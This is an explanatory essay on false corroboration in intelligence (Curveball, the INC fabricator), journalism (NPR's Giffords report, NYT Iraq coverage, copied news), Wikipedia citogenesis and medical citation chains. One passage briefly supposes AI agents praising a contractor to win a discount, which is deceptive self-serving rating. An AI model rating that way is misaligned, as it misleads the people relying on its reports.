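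Curveball's reports also affected judgments on subjects about which he claimed no inside knowledge. An analyst told the WMD Commission that the reports had pushed the chemical weapons experts towards bolder judgments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. "Much of the CW confidence was built on the BW confidence," the analyst said, meaning chemical and biological weapons. Policymakers then saw alarming findings about two kinds of weapon, both influenced by one man's reports. The Commission found a similar problem in the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles that the president receives each morning, where repeated articles on one topic gave an impression of confirmation even when they all came from one source.

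In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that other sources had corroborated an eyewitness account of mobile biological weapons plants. That spring, coalition forces in Iraq found two trailers that the CIA said were probably such plants. The eyewitness, Curveball, was shown photographs and said that some components resembled those he had described. His agreement added no support, because the trailers should have been used to check his account. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

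Investigators in Iraq finally checked Curveball's history. His supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme had begun. Travel records showed he was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at one of the plants. When the CIA first questioned him directly, in March 2004, he could not explain the wall.

### A fabrication notice that did not stop the report

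The Iraqi National Congress (INC) had spent years campaigning for Saddam Hussein's overthrow. In early 2002 its representatives in Washington introduced the DIA to a source who said that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories to evade inspectors. The CIA's operations directorate and a foreign service soon judged that he was making things up. In May 2002 the DIA issued a *fabrication notice*, which warns other agencies that a source has invented information. Two months later analysts were using his report again, and it went into the October estimate and then into Powell's speech.

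The notice failed because the DIA had sent it as a separate message and had neither recalled the original report nor attached the warning to it. An analyst who found the report in a database saw nothing wrong with it. To know not to use it, the analyst had to remember the notice and recognise that the report came from that source, which was often not obvious from the text. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check Powell's speech, but he raised no objection because he did not realise that the passage on mobile laboratories used the INC source.

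The agencies identified the fabricator within months, but they had no link from their verdict on him to his report and to everything colleagues had based on it. Anyone designing withdrawal notices for AI agents' ratings would face the same problem.

### Agreement without copying

Since the INC had supplied one of the sources who seemed to confirm Curveball, many people suspected that it had coached Curveball too. CIA investigators found no evidence that the INC or anyone else had directed him, and concluded that he had no connection with the INC. They concluded that the INC had directed a different source, who reported the possible construction of a nuclear facility. The WMD Commission judged that the two INC sources in the estimate had a negligible effect on the estimate's overall conclusions.

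If Curveball and the INC source did not copy each other, a shared incentive may explain part of their agreement. The CIA thought Curveball had lied to obtain permanent asylum. One of its officers observed that his information had improved markedly over time and that he had less to offer once he had secured residence. The INC wanted a change of government in Baghdad. A story about forbidden weapons served both aims. Like the agents who praise a contractor to get a discount, such witnesses have a reason to say the same thing whether or not it is true.

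An incentive to accuse Iraq does not explain why both men chose mobile laboratories. The agents in the contractor example only had to choose between praise and blame, but these sources gave the same unusual detail. They may have drawn on common background material. The idea of mobile production was already known from documents UN inspectors had found, and the parts of Curveball's story that the CIA could confirm were in published literature or visible at places that may have been open to anyone. Interviewers can also reveal through their questions what they hope to hear, though whether this happened here is conjecture. The second asylum seeker is even harder to explain, because the DIA never established why he had withdrawn his statement. Press coverage could not settle the question either, because some newspapers relied on exiles from the same circles.

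Shared incentives and common background material are therefore a plausible explanation for the agreement, though nobody has proved that they caused it. They would also be harder to detect than coaching, because an investigator who looks for contact between the witnesses may find none.

### New rules for citing and recalling sources

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which has overseen the US intelligence agencies since 2005, has issued rules that address several of these failures. *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), which dates from 2007 and was last revised in January 2015, requires analysts to put numbered endnotes in their assessments and to cite the "most original source" that presents the information in usable form. An analyst who learned of a contract from a DIA report would have to cite the foreign service's report behind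 it, if that was available. This makes it easier to see when one agency is repeating another.

Each citation also needs a *source descriptor*, a short account of what affects the source's quality, such as its access to the facts, its motives and any possible deception. Readers could have learned from a descriptor for Curveball that no American agency had been able to question him. In the 2002 estimate, analysts called him "credible", apparently meaning only that his story was technically plausible.

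A *source summary statement* covers the sources as a group. It should explain their strengths and weaknesses, which matter most to the main judgments, and which are "meaningfully corroborative or conflicting". This part of the directive comes closest to addressing whether reports are independent. However, ODNI only "strongly encourages" such statements, and the directive does not define meaningful corroboration or provide a test for it.

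A summary statement is also only as good as its author's understanding of the sources. In December 2002 an assistant to the CIA's deputy director wrote a memorandum on Curveball. It did much of what a summary statement should do by naming him as the primary source, noting that the Germans might be losing confidence in him, and listing the supporting evidence, including the contractors' test and a report from a second émigré. The memorandum still presented Curveball as credible, because its author and the weapons analysts believed the supporting evidence was good.

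A companion directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), sets nine standards for analysis. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternative explanations and explain how uncertain they are. If analysts had applied these standards to the wall at Curveball's site, they would have had to seriously consider that he was lying, as an alternative to Iraq hiding something. The directive lists the quantity and quality of source material among the grounds for confidence, but it contains no instruction to discount material that comes from one source.

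Fabrication notices no longer exist under that name. John Negroponte, who as UN ambassador had repeated the uranium claim in December 2002, became the first Director of National Intelligence and signed a new recall policy in August 2005. The policy continues in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Standards and Procedures for Revised or Recalled Intelligence Products* (2020). An agency that loses confidence in a source must now issue a *substantive recall* withdrawing the report. It must send the recall, with the reason, to everyone who received the original, and should link the two electronically where possible. Agencies must also be able to find their own assessments that repeat or rely on a recalled report, and must tell the readers of those assessments. ODNI's *XML Data Encoding Specification for Revision Recall* provides a machine-readable format for the notices.

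This would fix the specific fault in the INC case. It would have helped less in the Niger case, where the CIA recalled three reports and the DIA kept citing a fourth. A recall applies to a particular report and whatever depends on it, so a false claim can survive in another report if nobody has recorded the connection between the two.

The most recent rule, ICS 206-01, took effect in December 2024 and covers public information, commercial data and intelligence drawn from open sources. Federal News Network reports that it sets out how officers should cite AI-generated reporting and AI services, including generative systems, and how they should describe whether a source is credible. It also directs agencies to limit the sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data. In GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, ODNI adviser Chris Rasmussen said that analysts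 who use an AI system's answers, judgments or scores should be able to cite them and how the system determined them. A reader could then see from the citations that two assessments used the same AI service, but would also need to know what data the service had used before they could tell whether it shared a source with anything else.

### Grading the source and the content separately

NATO forces and many intelligence and police services use a two-part scale that is older than any of these safeguards. They grade the source's reliability from A (completely reliable) to F (impossible to judge) and the information's credibility from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 6 (impossible to judge). The two grades are separate because a source's reliability does not determine whether a particular piece of information is true.

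The DIA did not make this separation when it handled Curveball. Its officials saw themselves as a "conduit" and thought that a source was validated if analysts found his information believable. The analysts believed it partly because it was detailed and fitted what they already expected. Nobody at the DIA had tried to establish whether Curveball was reliable, so he should have been graded F, however convincing his information seemed.

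The scale is weaker on independence. Its highest grade for content requires confirmation by other sources, and someone has to judge whether those sources are separate. An officer who took the INC source for an independent witness could have given Curveball's information a 1, and later readers could not have detected the mistake from the grade. In *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production* (2019), Daniel Irwin and David Mandel argued more generally that such methods hide the subjective element in these judgments instead of guiding it. They recommended numerical probabilities, closer cooperation between collectors and analysts, and re-evaluation as new information arrives.

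There is little evidence that the post-2003 rules prevent false corroboration. ICD 203 requires every agency to evaluate samples of its work against the standards, and ODNI to report its findings to Congress. These reviews can show whether analysts cite and describe their sources properly. But an assessment could pass and still count one source twice if neither its author nor the reviewer knew of the connection. Measuring the effect on accuracy would require comparing judgments made with and without the rules, or checking many past judgments against what turned out to be true, and the directives cite no research of either kind. The main argument for the rules is that they address known failures. That argument is stronger for recalls, where the fault was mechanical, than for summary statements, where analysts had to exercise judgment.

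### How secrecy defeats checks of independence

Intelligence services have good reasons to protect their sources. CIA officers warned in early 2003 that Iraq would kill Curveball's family if his identity became known. But a reader can't judge whether two reports are independent without knowing something about where each came from, which is the information services guard most closely.

The German service refused to let the CIA question Curveball, saying that he would not speak to Americans and spoke no English. When an American official met him in May 2000 for a medical evaluation, he spoke excellent English. Prados recounts that the Germans also withheld the transcripts of his interviews, so the CIA had to work from the DIA's translations. Another allied service kept vouching for Curveball's core reporting but would not give details of any sources who might corroborate him. In the Niger case,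 the British told the IAEA that they could not share their intelligence because it came from another government.

Even by weighing the reports more carefully, the CIA could not have known whether an ally's unnamed source was new or one it already had. As in Bara's two-witness case, the report would read the same either way. The CIA could have discounted the report according to how often allies' sources overlap, but it would have needed records of past overlaps, which are hard to compile when allies keep their sources secret.

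Secrecy within the US government had similar effects. Messages about the Germans' trouble in handling Curveball reached the CIA's weapons analysts but not analysts at other agencies, so the others had less reason to doubt him. Under the current rules, some readers still learn less about sources than others. ODNI's sourcing directive has agencies modify or remove source details in versions of an assessment for people with lower security clearances, and remove them entirely before public release.

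If each human source had a fixed, arbitrary number, readers could tell whether two reports shared a source without learning the source's name. The directive already allows a less secret version of a document to keep the document's identifying number after other details are removed. But that number identifies only the document, so Curveball's hundred reports would have had a hundred different numbers. Source numbers would solve this within one country's agencies. Services in different countries would also have to tell one another when their sources overlap, which may reveal more than they are willing to share.

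This reluctance helps sellers of false information. Martino could offer the same file to one buyer after another, because a service that keeps its purchases secret will not find out who else has read it. The French discovered that the CIA's information matched his file only because the CIA's questions became specific enough for them to recognise the details.

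## Why does the two-source rule fail to stop circular reports in journalism?

Many newsrooms won't publish a contested fact until two sources have confirmed it. Journalists call anyone who gives them information a source, whether or not that person observed anything, so two sources may both be passing on the same rumour. The rule protects readers only if the two accounts have separate origins.

The written rules of large news organisations cover the quality of sources as well as their number. The Washington Post, in standards reproduced by Accountable Journalism, prefers at least two sources for facts that depend on confidential informants, and says they "should be independent of each other". It also prefers sources with first-hand or direct knowledge. The Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose stories other outlets reprint, had stricter rules as of January 2009. It required more than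 one source, except in rare cases where an authoritative figure supplied the material. Before agreeing to use anonymous information, reporters also had to ask how the source knew it was accurate and make sure the source had direct knowledge.

Independence and first-hand knowledge are different. Two officials who each heard about an event from a different eyewitness are both second-hand sources, but they may well be independent. Two eyewitnesses both have first-hand knowledge, but they may misread the scene in the same way because they stood in the same spot. First-hand knowledge is easier to check, because a reporter can ask a source about it, while checking independence means comparing where both accounts came from. Counting sources is even easier, and under time pressure it may be the only check anyone makes.

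### NPR's two sources for a death that had not happened

On 8 January 2011 a gunman shot Gabrielle Giffords, a member of the US Congress, in the head at a shopping centre in Tucson, Arizona. At 2:01 p.m. Eastern time the public radio network NPR announced that she had died. She was in surgery, and she survived. NPR's executive editor apologised the next day in *Editor's Note* (Meyer, 2011) and explained that the information had come from "two different governmental sources".

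According to the Arizona Daily Star's account on This Is Tucson, one source, in the local sheriff's department, had talked to Mark Moran, news director of the Phoenix radio station KJZZ. The other, in a congressional office, had talked to Audie Cornish, NPR's correspondent on Capitol Hill. Neither source spoke to the editor who put the story on air.

NPR's ombudsman, Alicia Shepard, found out where each source had got the information (quoted in MPR News, 2011). The congressional source had heard about the death in a meeting on Capitol Hill. Moran had relied on contacts in law enforcement, a reporter at his own station and "very early reports on NPR.org". One of NPR's two confirmations therefore rested partly on NPR's own website. If those early reports already mentioned a death, Moran was repeating NPR's own claim back to it. If they described only the shooting, they may just have made the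 rumour easier to believe.

Shepard later wrote to Poynter (2011), a journalism institute, that NPR had failed to ask either source, "How do you know that?" She wrote that the sheriff's deputy would have had to answer that he was repeating a rumour.

Shortly after the broadcast, a friend who was sitting with Giffords's mother outside the operating room called NPR's Tucson correspondent, Ted Robbins, and told him that Giffords was alive and in surgery. Robbins called NPR, and the editor on duty told him that she had two sources. MPR News' *More gaffes revealed in incorrect Giffords report* (2011) recounts that NPR was sticking to the story for that reason. Robbins told the Star that he replied, "That's not good enough," and that NPR then stopped reporting the death. Both accounts may be true of the same conversation. Either way, the editor first weighed two sources against one, although her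 two sources had only heard that Giffords was dead and Robbins's friend was with the family at the hospital.

A source also needs first-hand knowledge of the particular fact in the story, which being near the event doesn't guarantee. David Folkenflik, NPR's media correspondent, wrote in messages collected by Poynter that people who see a bullet go through someone's head may well be convinced that the person is dead, and say so. Several witnesses at the shopping centre could have made that mistake without talking to one another, because they had all seen the same wound. By early afternoon, only people in touch with the hospital could have known whether Giffords was alive.

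AP had much the same material as NPR but did not report that Giffords had died. *When Restraint Pays Off* (Rieder, 2011) quotes an internal AP memo about that afternoon. Two Capitol Hill sources told an AP reporter in Washington that they thought Giffords was dead but didn't know it first-hand. A colleague in Phoenix was talking to Arizona Democratic officials who weren't sure either. AP had enough sources to satisfy a simple count, but its editors held the story because none of these sources was in a position to know. This is a single case, but the comparison is unusually close because both organisations were covering the same event and had sources on Capitol Hill.

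Meyer drew a similar lesson in an interview with WNYC Studios. He said NPR generally had "a two- or three-source rule", but an editor had to judge whether the sources could have definitive first-hand knowledge. NPR's procedure also required a senior editor to take part in the decision, but none had. Afterwards NPR reaffirmed both requirements and named a hospital or a family member as the best kind of source.

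### How other outlets added apparent confirmations

NPR broadcast the error only once, but repeated it on its website, in email alerts and on Twitter. CNN, Fox News, Reuters, CBS and the New York Times website soon reported the death too. A listener who changed stations to check would have found what looked like confirmation.

| Outlet | Basis for reporting the death | Time until it corrected the report |
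|---|---|---|
| NPR | Two unnamed government sources | Minutes |
| CNN | NPR, and two unnamed government sources | About 15 minutes |
| ABC News website | Other outlets' reports | About 10 minutes |
| Arizona Daily Star website | CNN and NPR | At most 10 minutes, by an editor's guess |
| KVOA, a Tucson television station | "Four independent sources", after NPR, Fox News and CNN had reported it | Under 10 minutes |

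CNN told Eggerton, in *NPR Explains Erroneous Report of Giffords' Death*, that both of its government sources had "been reliable with information in the past". A source's good record is little help if the source could not have known this fact. NPR and CNN together seemed to have four government sources, but neither named them, so outsiders could not tell whether the two pairs overlapped or had heard the same rumour. Rachel Sklar, a media writer who followed the coverage live, noted that CNN had at first cited NPR.

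The Star credited CNN and NPR with the report of Giffords's death, so its readers could see that the paper was not vouching for it. But they could not see that CNN had relied on NPR, so the two large news organisations seemed to corroborate each other. The paper was close to publishing the same claim from its own sources when the national reports appeared. It withdrew the story after Giffords's spokesman said she was alive.

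KVOA's manager said that four independent sources had given his reporters the wrong information. If four independent sources were each wrong 30 per cent of the time, all four would be wrong about the same story less than 1 per cent of the time. The four more likely relied on a common rumour or on the broadcasts themselves, though the manager did not identify them. Poynter (2012) later praised Arizona's local media, saying that none of them had reported the death, but the Star's and KVOA's own accounts contradict this.

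### Exiles' claims and the officials who confirmed them

At NPR the sources were apparently honest, and one more question would have exposed the problem. The New York Times had a harder case in its coverage of Iraq's supposed weapons before and just after the 2003 invasion. In an editors' note on 26 May 2004, the newspaper admitted that many of its faulty articles had depended on Iraqi informants, defectors and exiles who wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein. According to the note, which Dawn quotes, officials "convinced of the need to intervene in Iraq" had often "eagerly confirmed" the exiles' accounts.

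The two-source rule counts an exile who tells a story and an official who confirms it as two sources, even if the official's information came from the same exiles. Ahmad Chalabi, the head of the Iraqi National Congress, had introduced New York Times reporters to other exiles, and the US government also paid him and his associates for information about Iraq's weapons. Officials who had received the exiles' information confirmed the exiles' stories to the press. The Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. Times’ latest misstep is also greatest* said "circular" hardly seemed a strong enough word for this arrangement. An official could confirm a story in good faith after reading the claim in a government document. Many officials also wanted the war, so some of the agreement may have come from a shared incentive.

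Asking "How do you know that?" works on an honest person who is repeating a rumour, but a liar can claim to have seen everything himself. In April 2003 the Times reporter Judith Miller, travelling with American weapons hunters in Iraq, described on television an Iraqi scientist who, she said, had worked on the weapons programmes and knew them first-hand. The question would not have been enough to test his account. According to PBS's *The New York Times WMD Coverage*, the editors' note conceded that the paper had never followed up on his truthfulness. Checking such a witness takes evidence he did not supply, or a second person who could have contradicted him and had no reason to protect his story.

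The Times also became a source for the officials who had informed it. On 8 September 2002 it published an article by Miller and Michael Gordon about aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The article relied heavily on administration officials. The same day, Vice President Dick Cheney cited it on television to support his claim that Iraq was seeking equipment to enrich uranium. He said he wanted to attribute the information to the Times because he could not discuss intelligence sources. To viewers, the article appeared to corroborate the vice president's claim, though much of its information had come from the administration.

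Miller replied to her critics that she and her colleagues had written about the available intelligence. That is a fair defence of an article that reports what officials believe, but not of one that cites a second official's agreement as evidence for the claim when both officials may have relied on the same exile.

### How much news is copied

Most copying in the news involves no mistake or deception. A local paper that reprints an agency story gives its readers coverage it could not afford to produce. The copies become a problem when someone finds the story in ten papers and treats them as ten independent reports.

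In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) measured how common such copies are before testing whether they mislead language models. They drew a random sample of 200,000 English articles from 6,877 outlets in CC-News, a public archive of news pages, covering 2017 to 2019. Their program broke the first 2,000 characters of each article into overlapping runs of five words. It linked two articles from different outlets if they shared an estimated 60 per cent or more of the runs that appeared in either. By this measure, 37,705 articles, or 18.9 per cent of the sample, had a near-copy in another outlet.

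The linked articles formed 12,243 groups. About 62 per cent involved only two outlets, but 835 involved six or more, and the largest involved up to 50.

To find out why the articles matched, the researchers classified 150 of the linked pairs.

| Reason for the match | Pairs out of 150 |
|---|---|
| Both carried the same news-agency story | 52 |
| One media group had shared an article among its titles | 40 |
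| Both had licensed the same material, such as a column | 22 |
| Both reproduced the same press release or statement | 8 |
| One had republished the other's article | 1 |
| The match was false, caused by shared text such as a login page | 27 |

Shared ownership and licensing together accounted for more pairs than agency stories did. A reader who looks only for an agency's name at the top of an article would miss those pairs.

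The false matches do not seem to have inflated the 18.9 per cent figure much. When the researchers removed text that recurred in at least 20 articles, the share of correct matches in the labelled sample rose from 82 to 97 per cent, but the share of linked articles stayed at 18.9 per cent. An AI assistant had drafted the labels. Two of the researchers then labelled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts or each other's answers. They agreed in every case on whether the articles really depended on each other, but chose the same category for only 84 pairs.

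Other features of the method make the figure too low. The sample holds about 28 per cent of the archive, so if a sampled article had exactly one copy in the archive, there was only about a 28 per cent chance that the sample included that copy. The program also depends on wording. It linked 92 per cent of test copies after the researchers cut the agency credit, the first line and the last third of the text, but none of the 600 versions that three language models had rewritten. The articles date from before such models were in wide use, so the method would probably miss more of today's copying because of machine rewriting.

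A second test checked whether an article named people, places or organisations that an earlier, similar article did not, since a reporter who had gathered news separately would probably mention some. It distinguished the machine rewrites from independent reports very well, but recognised only 17 per cent of the articles that people had derived from a common source. Metales and colleagues therefore treat 18.9 per cent as a lower bound on copied text, and do not claim that the remaining articles are independent.

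Earlier research in Britain produced a much higher figure by measuring reliance on outside material. According to Metales and colleagues' summary, Lewis, Williams and Franklin (2008) found that most articles in the national newspapers relied wholly or mainly on agency copy or public-relations material. A reporter can rewrite an entire press release without adding a new source root. The British study would count such an article, but a comparison of wording might miss it.

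### How a Wikipedia edit becomes its own proof

On Wikipedia, a claim can come back to the page where it started. Someone adds a statement without a source. A journalist repeats it in an article without mentioning Wikipedia. A Wikipedia editor looking for a source then finds the article and cites it. The statement now has a citation that looks reliable, although the cited article took it from Wikipedia. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this process "citogenesis" in his web comic *xkcd* in November 2011.

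The Casio F-91W, a digital watch, went on sale in 1989. In 2009 somebody entered 1991 as the release year in its Wikipedia article, and in 2011 a BBC article repeated the date. People who contacted primary sources repeatedly confirmed the 1989 date, but the wrong year was difficult to remove because Wikipedia's editors usually treat the BBC as reliable. They restored the right year only after KSNV, a Las Vegas television station, described the mistake in a 2019 article, which they cited.

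Wikipedia's verifiability policy tells editors not to cite Wikipedia itself, websites that mirror it or publications that rely on its material. But editors can apply the last part only if the publication discloses where it got the information or someone works it out. Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of a page, so editors can check whether a claim was there before the cited article came out. If it was, and no older publication contains it, the article may well have copied it from Wikipedia. The 2009 edit and the 2011 article fit this pattern.

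Wikipedia's preference for published sources normally protects it from editors who make things up, but here it made the error harder to correct. A newsroom would have given priority to someone with direct knowledge of the watch's release, whereas Wikipedia's editors needed a published source, and the one they had was wrong.

### Do newsrooms follow their own safeguards?

AP and the Post had rules on first-hand knowledge or independence before 2011, and NPR had a procedure for involving senior editors. Most of the available evidence on how closely newsrooms follow such rules is discouraging. Andrew Alexander, the Post's ombudsman, wrote that some of the paper's standards on anonymous sources were "routinely ignored", according to Adweek's *A Few WaPo News Notes*. In two weeks of the Post's news blogs, he counted more than 20 unnamed sources with no explanation of their quality or why they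 needed anonymity, as iMediaEthics' *WaPo Bloggers Not Following Anonymous Sources Guidelines* reported. The press critic Jay Rosen wrote in a letter in Poynter's *Romenesko Letters* that ombudsmen at both the Post and the Times had repeatedly found their newsrooms breaking the rules on anonymous sources, and he wondered whether the written policy was the actual policy.

Alexander's count covers only what the blogs told readers. A reporter may have asked a source the right questions and left out the answers, or described a source fully without asking how the source knew. The count also doesn't give a rate, because there is no total to compare it with. To measure whether newsrooms check that their sources are independent, researchers would have to go through reporters' notes. The evidence here comes mainly from inquiries into conspicuous failures, which are a poor guide to ordinary practice.

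A rule to credit the original outlet is easier to follow than the two-source rule. The trade site Journalism.co.uk reported in *Associated Press to increase attribution to other news sites and sources* that AP had adopted guidelines to name the source of information it had not gathered or confirmed itself. If every outlet did this, readers could trace many copies back to one report. But outlets that reprint agency stories sometimes remove the credit, which is why Metales and colleagues left it out of their test copies. The Star's experience with Giffords also shows that a credit helps little when it names two outlets and one of them has relied on the other.

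Cautions have to appear next to the claims they qualify. Shepard praised NPR's news blog for warning readers on the day of the shooting that nothing was certain. MPR News objected that the warning was in the first entry of a live blog, so newer entries pushed it towards the bottom of the page. A reader who saw only the entry about the death would have missed it. Analysts similarly missed the DIA's fabrication notice because it was separate from the report.

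Outlets corrected the Giffords story quickly, several of them after hearing from people closer to the facts, such as her spokesman and officials on the scene. But her husband, Mark Kelly, had already seen the news on television while flying to Tucson with his family, and he believed for 15 or 20 minutes that she had died. The Times took more than a year to publish its note on Iraq. Even a prompt correction applies only to the outlet's own report. Intelligence agencies must notify everyone who received a recalled report, but newspapers and broadcasters have no similar general duty, so an outlet that has copied a mistake must notice the correction itself.

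Outlets also need to keep old versions of their stories so that people can later work out who copied whom. The Star updated its story on the shooting 168 times, and its computer system automatically deleted the early versions. Its own reporters had to rely on an editor's guess about how long the false report had been online.

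## How do chains of citation turn a weak claim into an accepted fact?

Unlike most newspaper articles, scholarly papers list the works they rely on, so a reader can trace a claim from paper to paper back to the original experiment, if there was one. But following every citation takes a long time, and few scholars do it. A claim can therefore seem well established because many papers repeat it, even if hardly anyone has tested it.

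### A claim about a muscle disease

Many specialists came to believe that in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, muscle fibres produce β amyloid and are damaged by it. This protein is better known for its role in Alzheimer's disease. At least 200 journal articles presented the belief as likely or established. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced every statement of the belief in the English-language papers that PubMed, a database of medical research, had indexed by October 2007, to find out what it was based on.

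He searched 766 papers and found 242 that discussed whether β amyloid or two related molecules were abnormally present in the patients' muscle. For each statement, he recorded which papers were cited and whether the citation supported the claim, opposed it or did neither. He also noted which papers contained *primary data*, meaning experimental results on the claim itself. The rest included reviews, and animal and cell-culture experiments that took the claim as their starting point. A colleague checked his readings of 17 per cent of the papers, including all those with primary data.

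Greenberg counted the citation paths formed by the 675 citations between these papers. A path is a chain of one or more citations that leads from one paper to another. He found 220,553 paths supporting the claim and 28 opposing it.

The number of citation paths grows much faster than the evidence. If a review cites four experiments and ten later papers cite the review, 40 paths lead from the later papers to the experiments. If ten more papers each cite all of those ten, they add another 400 paths without any new experiment. In Greenberg's network, supportive citations increased sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, while supportive paths increased 777-fold. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95 per cent of all the paths, and one of them lay on 63 per cent.

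These reviews and a few other influential papers repeatedly cited the same four papers with primary data. All four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other. None of the four gave figures for how many muscle fibres contained the molecules, and their tests did not reliably distinguish β amyloid from the protein it is made from.

Six other papers contained data that weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of them, separate laboratories examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Two more papers came from the laboratory behind the supportive papers. Its researchers had found two of the molecules in regenerating muscle in every other muscle disease they examined, so the molecules were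 not specific to this one. They cited other primary data on β amyloid 104 times but never again cited one of these two papers.

Greenberg gave names to the ways in which authors had distorted the evidence.

| Distortion | What the author does | Example from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Citation bias | Ignores papers that conflict with the claim | Of 214 citations to primary data, 94 per cent went to the four supportive papers and 6 per cent to the six contrary ones |
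| Amplification | Supports the claim by citing papers that have no data on it | Most paths ran through a few reviews |
| Citation diversion | Cites a paper but changes its meaning | Three papers cited a study as confirmation, although it had found no β amyloid in three of five patients and little in the others |
| Citation transmutation | Cites a hypothesis as a fact | A suggestion that deposits "may represent early changes" became a statement that they come first |
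| Dead-end citation | Cites a paper that does not discuss the claim | 9 of 37 citations about when the deposits appear |
| Back door invention | Cites a brief abstract as if it were a full paper | 17 citations to 12 abstracts |

Over the next ten years, the three citations that misdescribed the study of five patients grew into 7,848 citation paths supporting the claim.

Most of the authors may have acted in good faith. No review mentioned the contrary data, so many may not have known about it. Greenberg suggests that the belief may be an *information cascade*, in which people see an advantage in accepting the prevailing view over any evidence of their own. Repeating an accepted claim can help a researcher get published and funded. Greenberg obtained nine successful grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health that discussed the claim, and found citation bias or invented support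 in eight. By Goldman's test, an author who would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true adds no support to it.

To see how much neglecting contrary papers mattered, Greenberg simulated a citation network in which every author who made the claim also cited the contrary data available at the time. He then identified the most authoritative papers using a method similar to those search engines use. In the real network, the authorities included the four supportive papers with primary data and none of the contrary papers. In the simulation, five of the six contrary papers also became authorities.

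The simulation shows how selective citation made the belief look uncontested, but it does not show that the belief is false, because Greenberg did no experiments on the muscle. He also studied only one belief, so his figures do not show how common such networks are.

### A letter about hospital patients

A citation chain can also mislead when it starts from a sound observation but later authors leave out its limits. In January 1980 the New England Journal of Medicine printed a five-sentence letter by Porter and Jick. They had examined the records of 39,946 hospital patients, about a third of whom had received opioid painkillers, and reported that addiction was rare among recipients with no history of it.

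In *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, Leung and colleagues (2017) identified 608 articles that had cited the letter and coded how each one used it. Of these, 439 (72 per cent) cited it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (81 per cent) did not mention that the patients in the letter had been in hospital. Eleven other letters that the journal printed around the same time had a median of 11 citations.

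The omission matters because the patients in the letter had received opioids during brief hospital stays, whereas doctors later prescribed the drugs for long-term conditions such as bad backs and arthritis. The letter contained no data on patients with those conditions. Yet one article that cited it claimed, according to CBS News, "This pain population with no abuse history is literally at no risk for addiction." A doctor who read similar reassurances in several articles could easily have thought that several teams had studied the question.

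Leung's team believe that these citations contributed to the opioid crisis in North America by easing doctors' fears of addiction, according to WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers Regrets That It Fed The Opioid Crisis*. That is plausible, but we cannot tell from a citation count how many prescriptions resulted. The Washington Times (2017) reported that citations rose considerably after the opioid OxyContin went on sale in 1995, so wider opioid use may also have led more authors to cite the letter. By the time the journal attached an editor's note to the letter in 2017, approving citations had already become much less common, according to Leung and colleagues.

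### When one trial counts as several

Medical researchers try to avoid such selective reading by writing *systematic reviews*, which involve searching for all the studies on a question. They often combine the results in a *meta-analysis*, a calculation that gives more precise studies more weight. The calculation normally assumes that each result comes from different patients, so including the same trial twice counts its patients twice.

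Tramèr, Reynolds and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of covert duplicate publication on meta-analysis*, measured this effect for ondansetron, a drug against nausea and vomiting after surgery. While preparing a review, they noticed that one large trial had been published three times. They then searched three databases, reference lists, journals and the manufacturer's list of trials, and looked for reports with similar data. When they were unsure about a match, they asked the reports' authors, and then the manufacturer if the question remained unresolved.

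Eighty-four reports described only 70 separate trials. Nine of the trials accounted for 23 of the reports, and only one of the 23 mentioned that the same data would appear elsewhere. Counting each report as a separate trial gave a total of 11,980 patients who had received ondansetron, but the true number was 8,645.

Even careful readers would have missed many of the duplicates. Four pairs of reports had no author in common, though each pair described a single trial. Some duplicates gave a different number of patients from the original, three described a different anaesthetic, and others mixed the old data with results from another trial. Authors confirmed the duplication of five trials, and the manufacturer confirmed a sixth. For two others, the authors did not reply, but the results in the reports were identical.

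The researchers then calculated how much the duplicates changed the drug's apparent benefit. They used the *number needed to treat*, which here is the number of patients who must receive the drug to prevent one of them from vomiting. A lower number means a more effective drug. The figures below are for a 4 mg injection against a placebo, the comparison with the most duplication.

| Reports in the calculation | Number of reports | Number needed to treat |
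|---|---|---|
| Trials without duplicates | 16 | 9.5 |
| Trials with duplicates, originals only | 3 | 3.9 |
| All originals | 19 | 6.4 |
| All originals and duplicates | 25 | 4.9 |

Tramèr and colleagues describe the fall from 6.4 to 4.9 as a 23 per cent overestimate of the drug's effect. Measured by patients helped, the overestimate is nearly a third, because the drug seems to prevent vomiting in about 20 patients out of 100 when the duplicates are included and about 16 when they are not.

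The duplicates made the drug look better because the trials with the best results were the ones duplicated. Random duplication would still have made the result look more certain than it was, but it would not have tended to favour the drug. All nine duplicated trials seem to have been sponsored by the manufacturer.

Ondansetron may be an unusually bad case. *Duplicate publication of articles used in meta-analysis in Korea* reports duplicates in six meta-analyses by Korean authors, or 6.9 per cent. The researchers could recalculate only two. The duplicates had raised the average effect from 2.01 to 2.14 in one and had not changed it in the other.

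### Counting studies and reading the originals

Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, requires its reviewers to group all the reports of one study and treat the study, rather than each report, as the unit of interest. *How publish-or-perish culture drives evidence fragmentation in oncology* lists clues that two reports share data, such as overlapping recruitment periods, similar sample sizes, the same eligibility criteria and related trial registration numbers.

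Researchers get a *trial registration number* by entering their trial in a public register, preferably before the first patient joins. The number is probably the most useful of these clues because it stays the same regardless of the report's authors or language. With such numbers, a reader could have matched the four pairs of ondansetron reports that had no author in common. But this works only if researchers register their trials and list in each report the number of every trial it covers.

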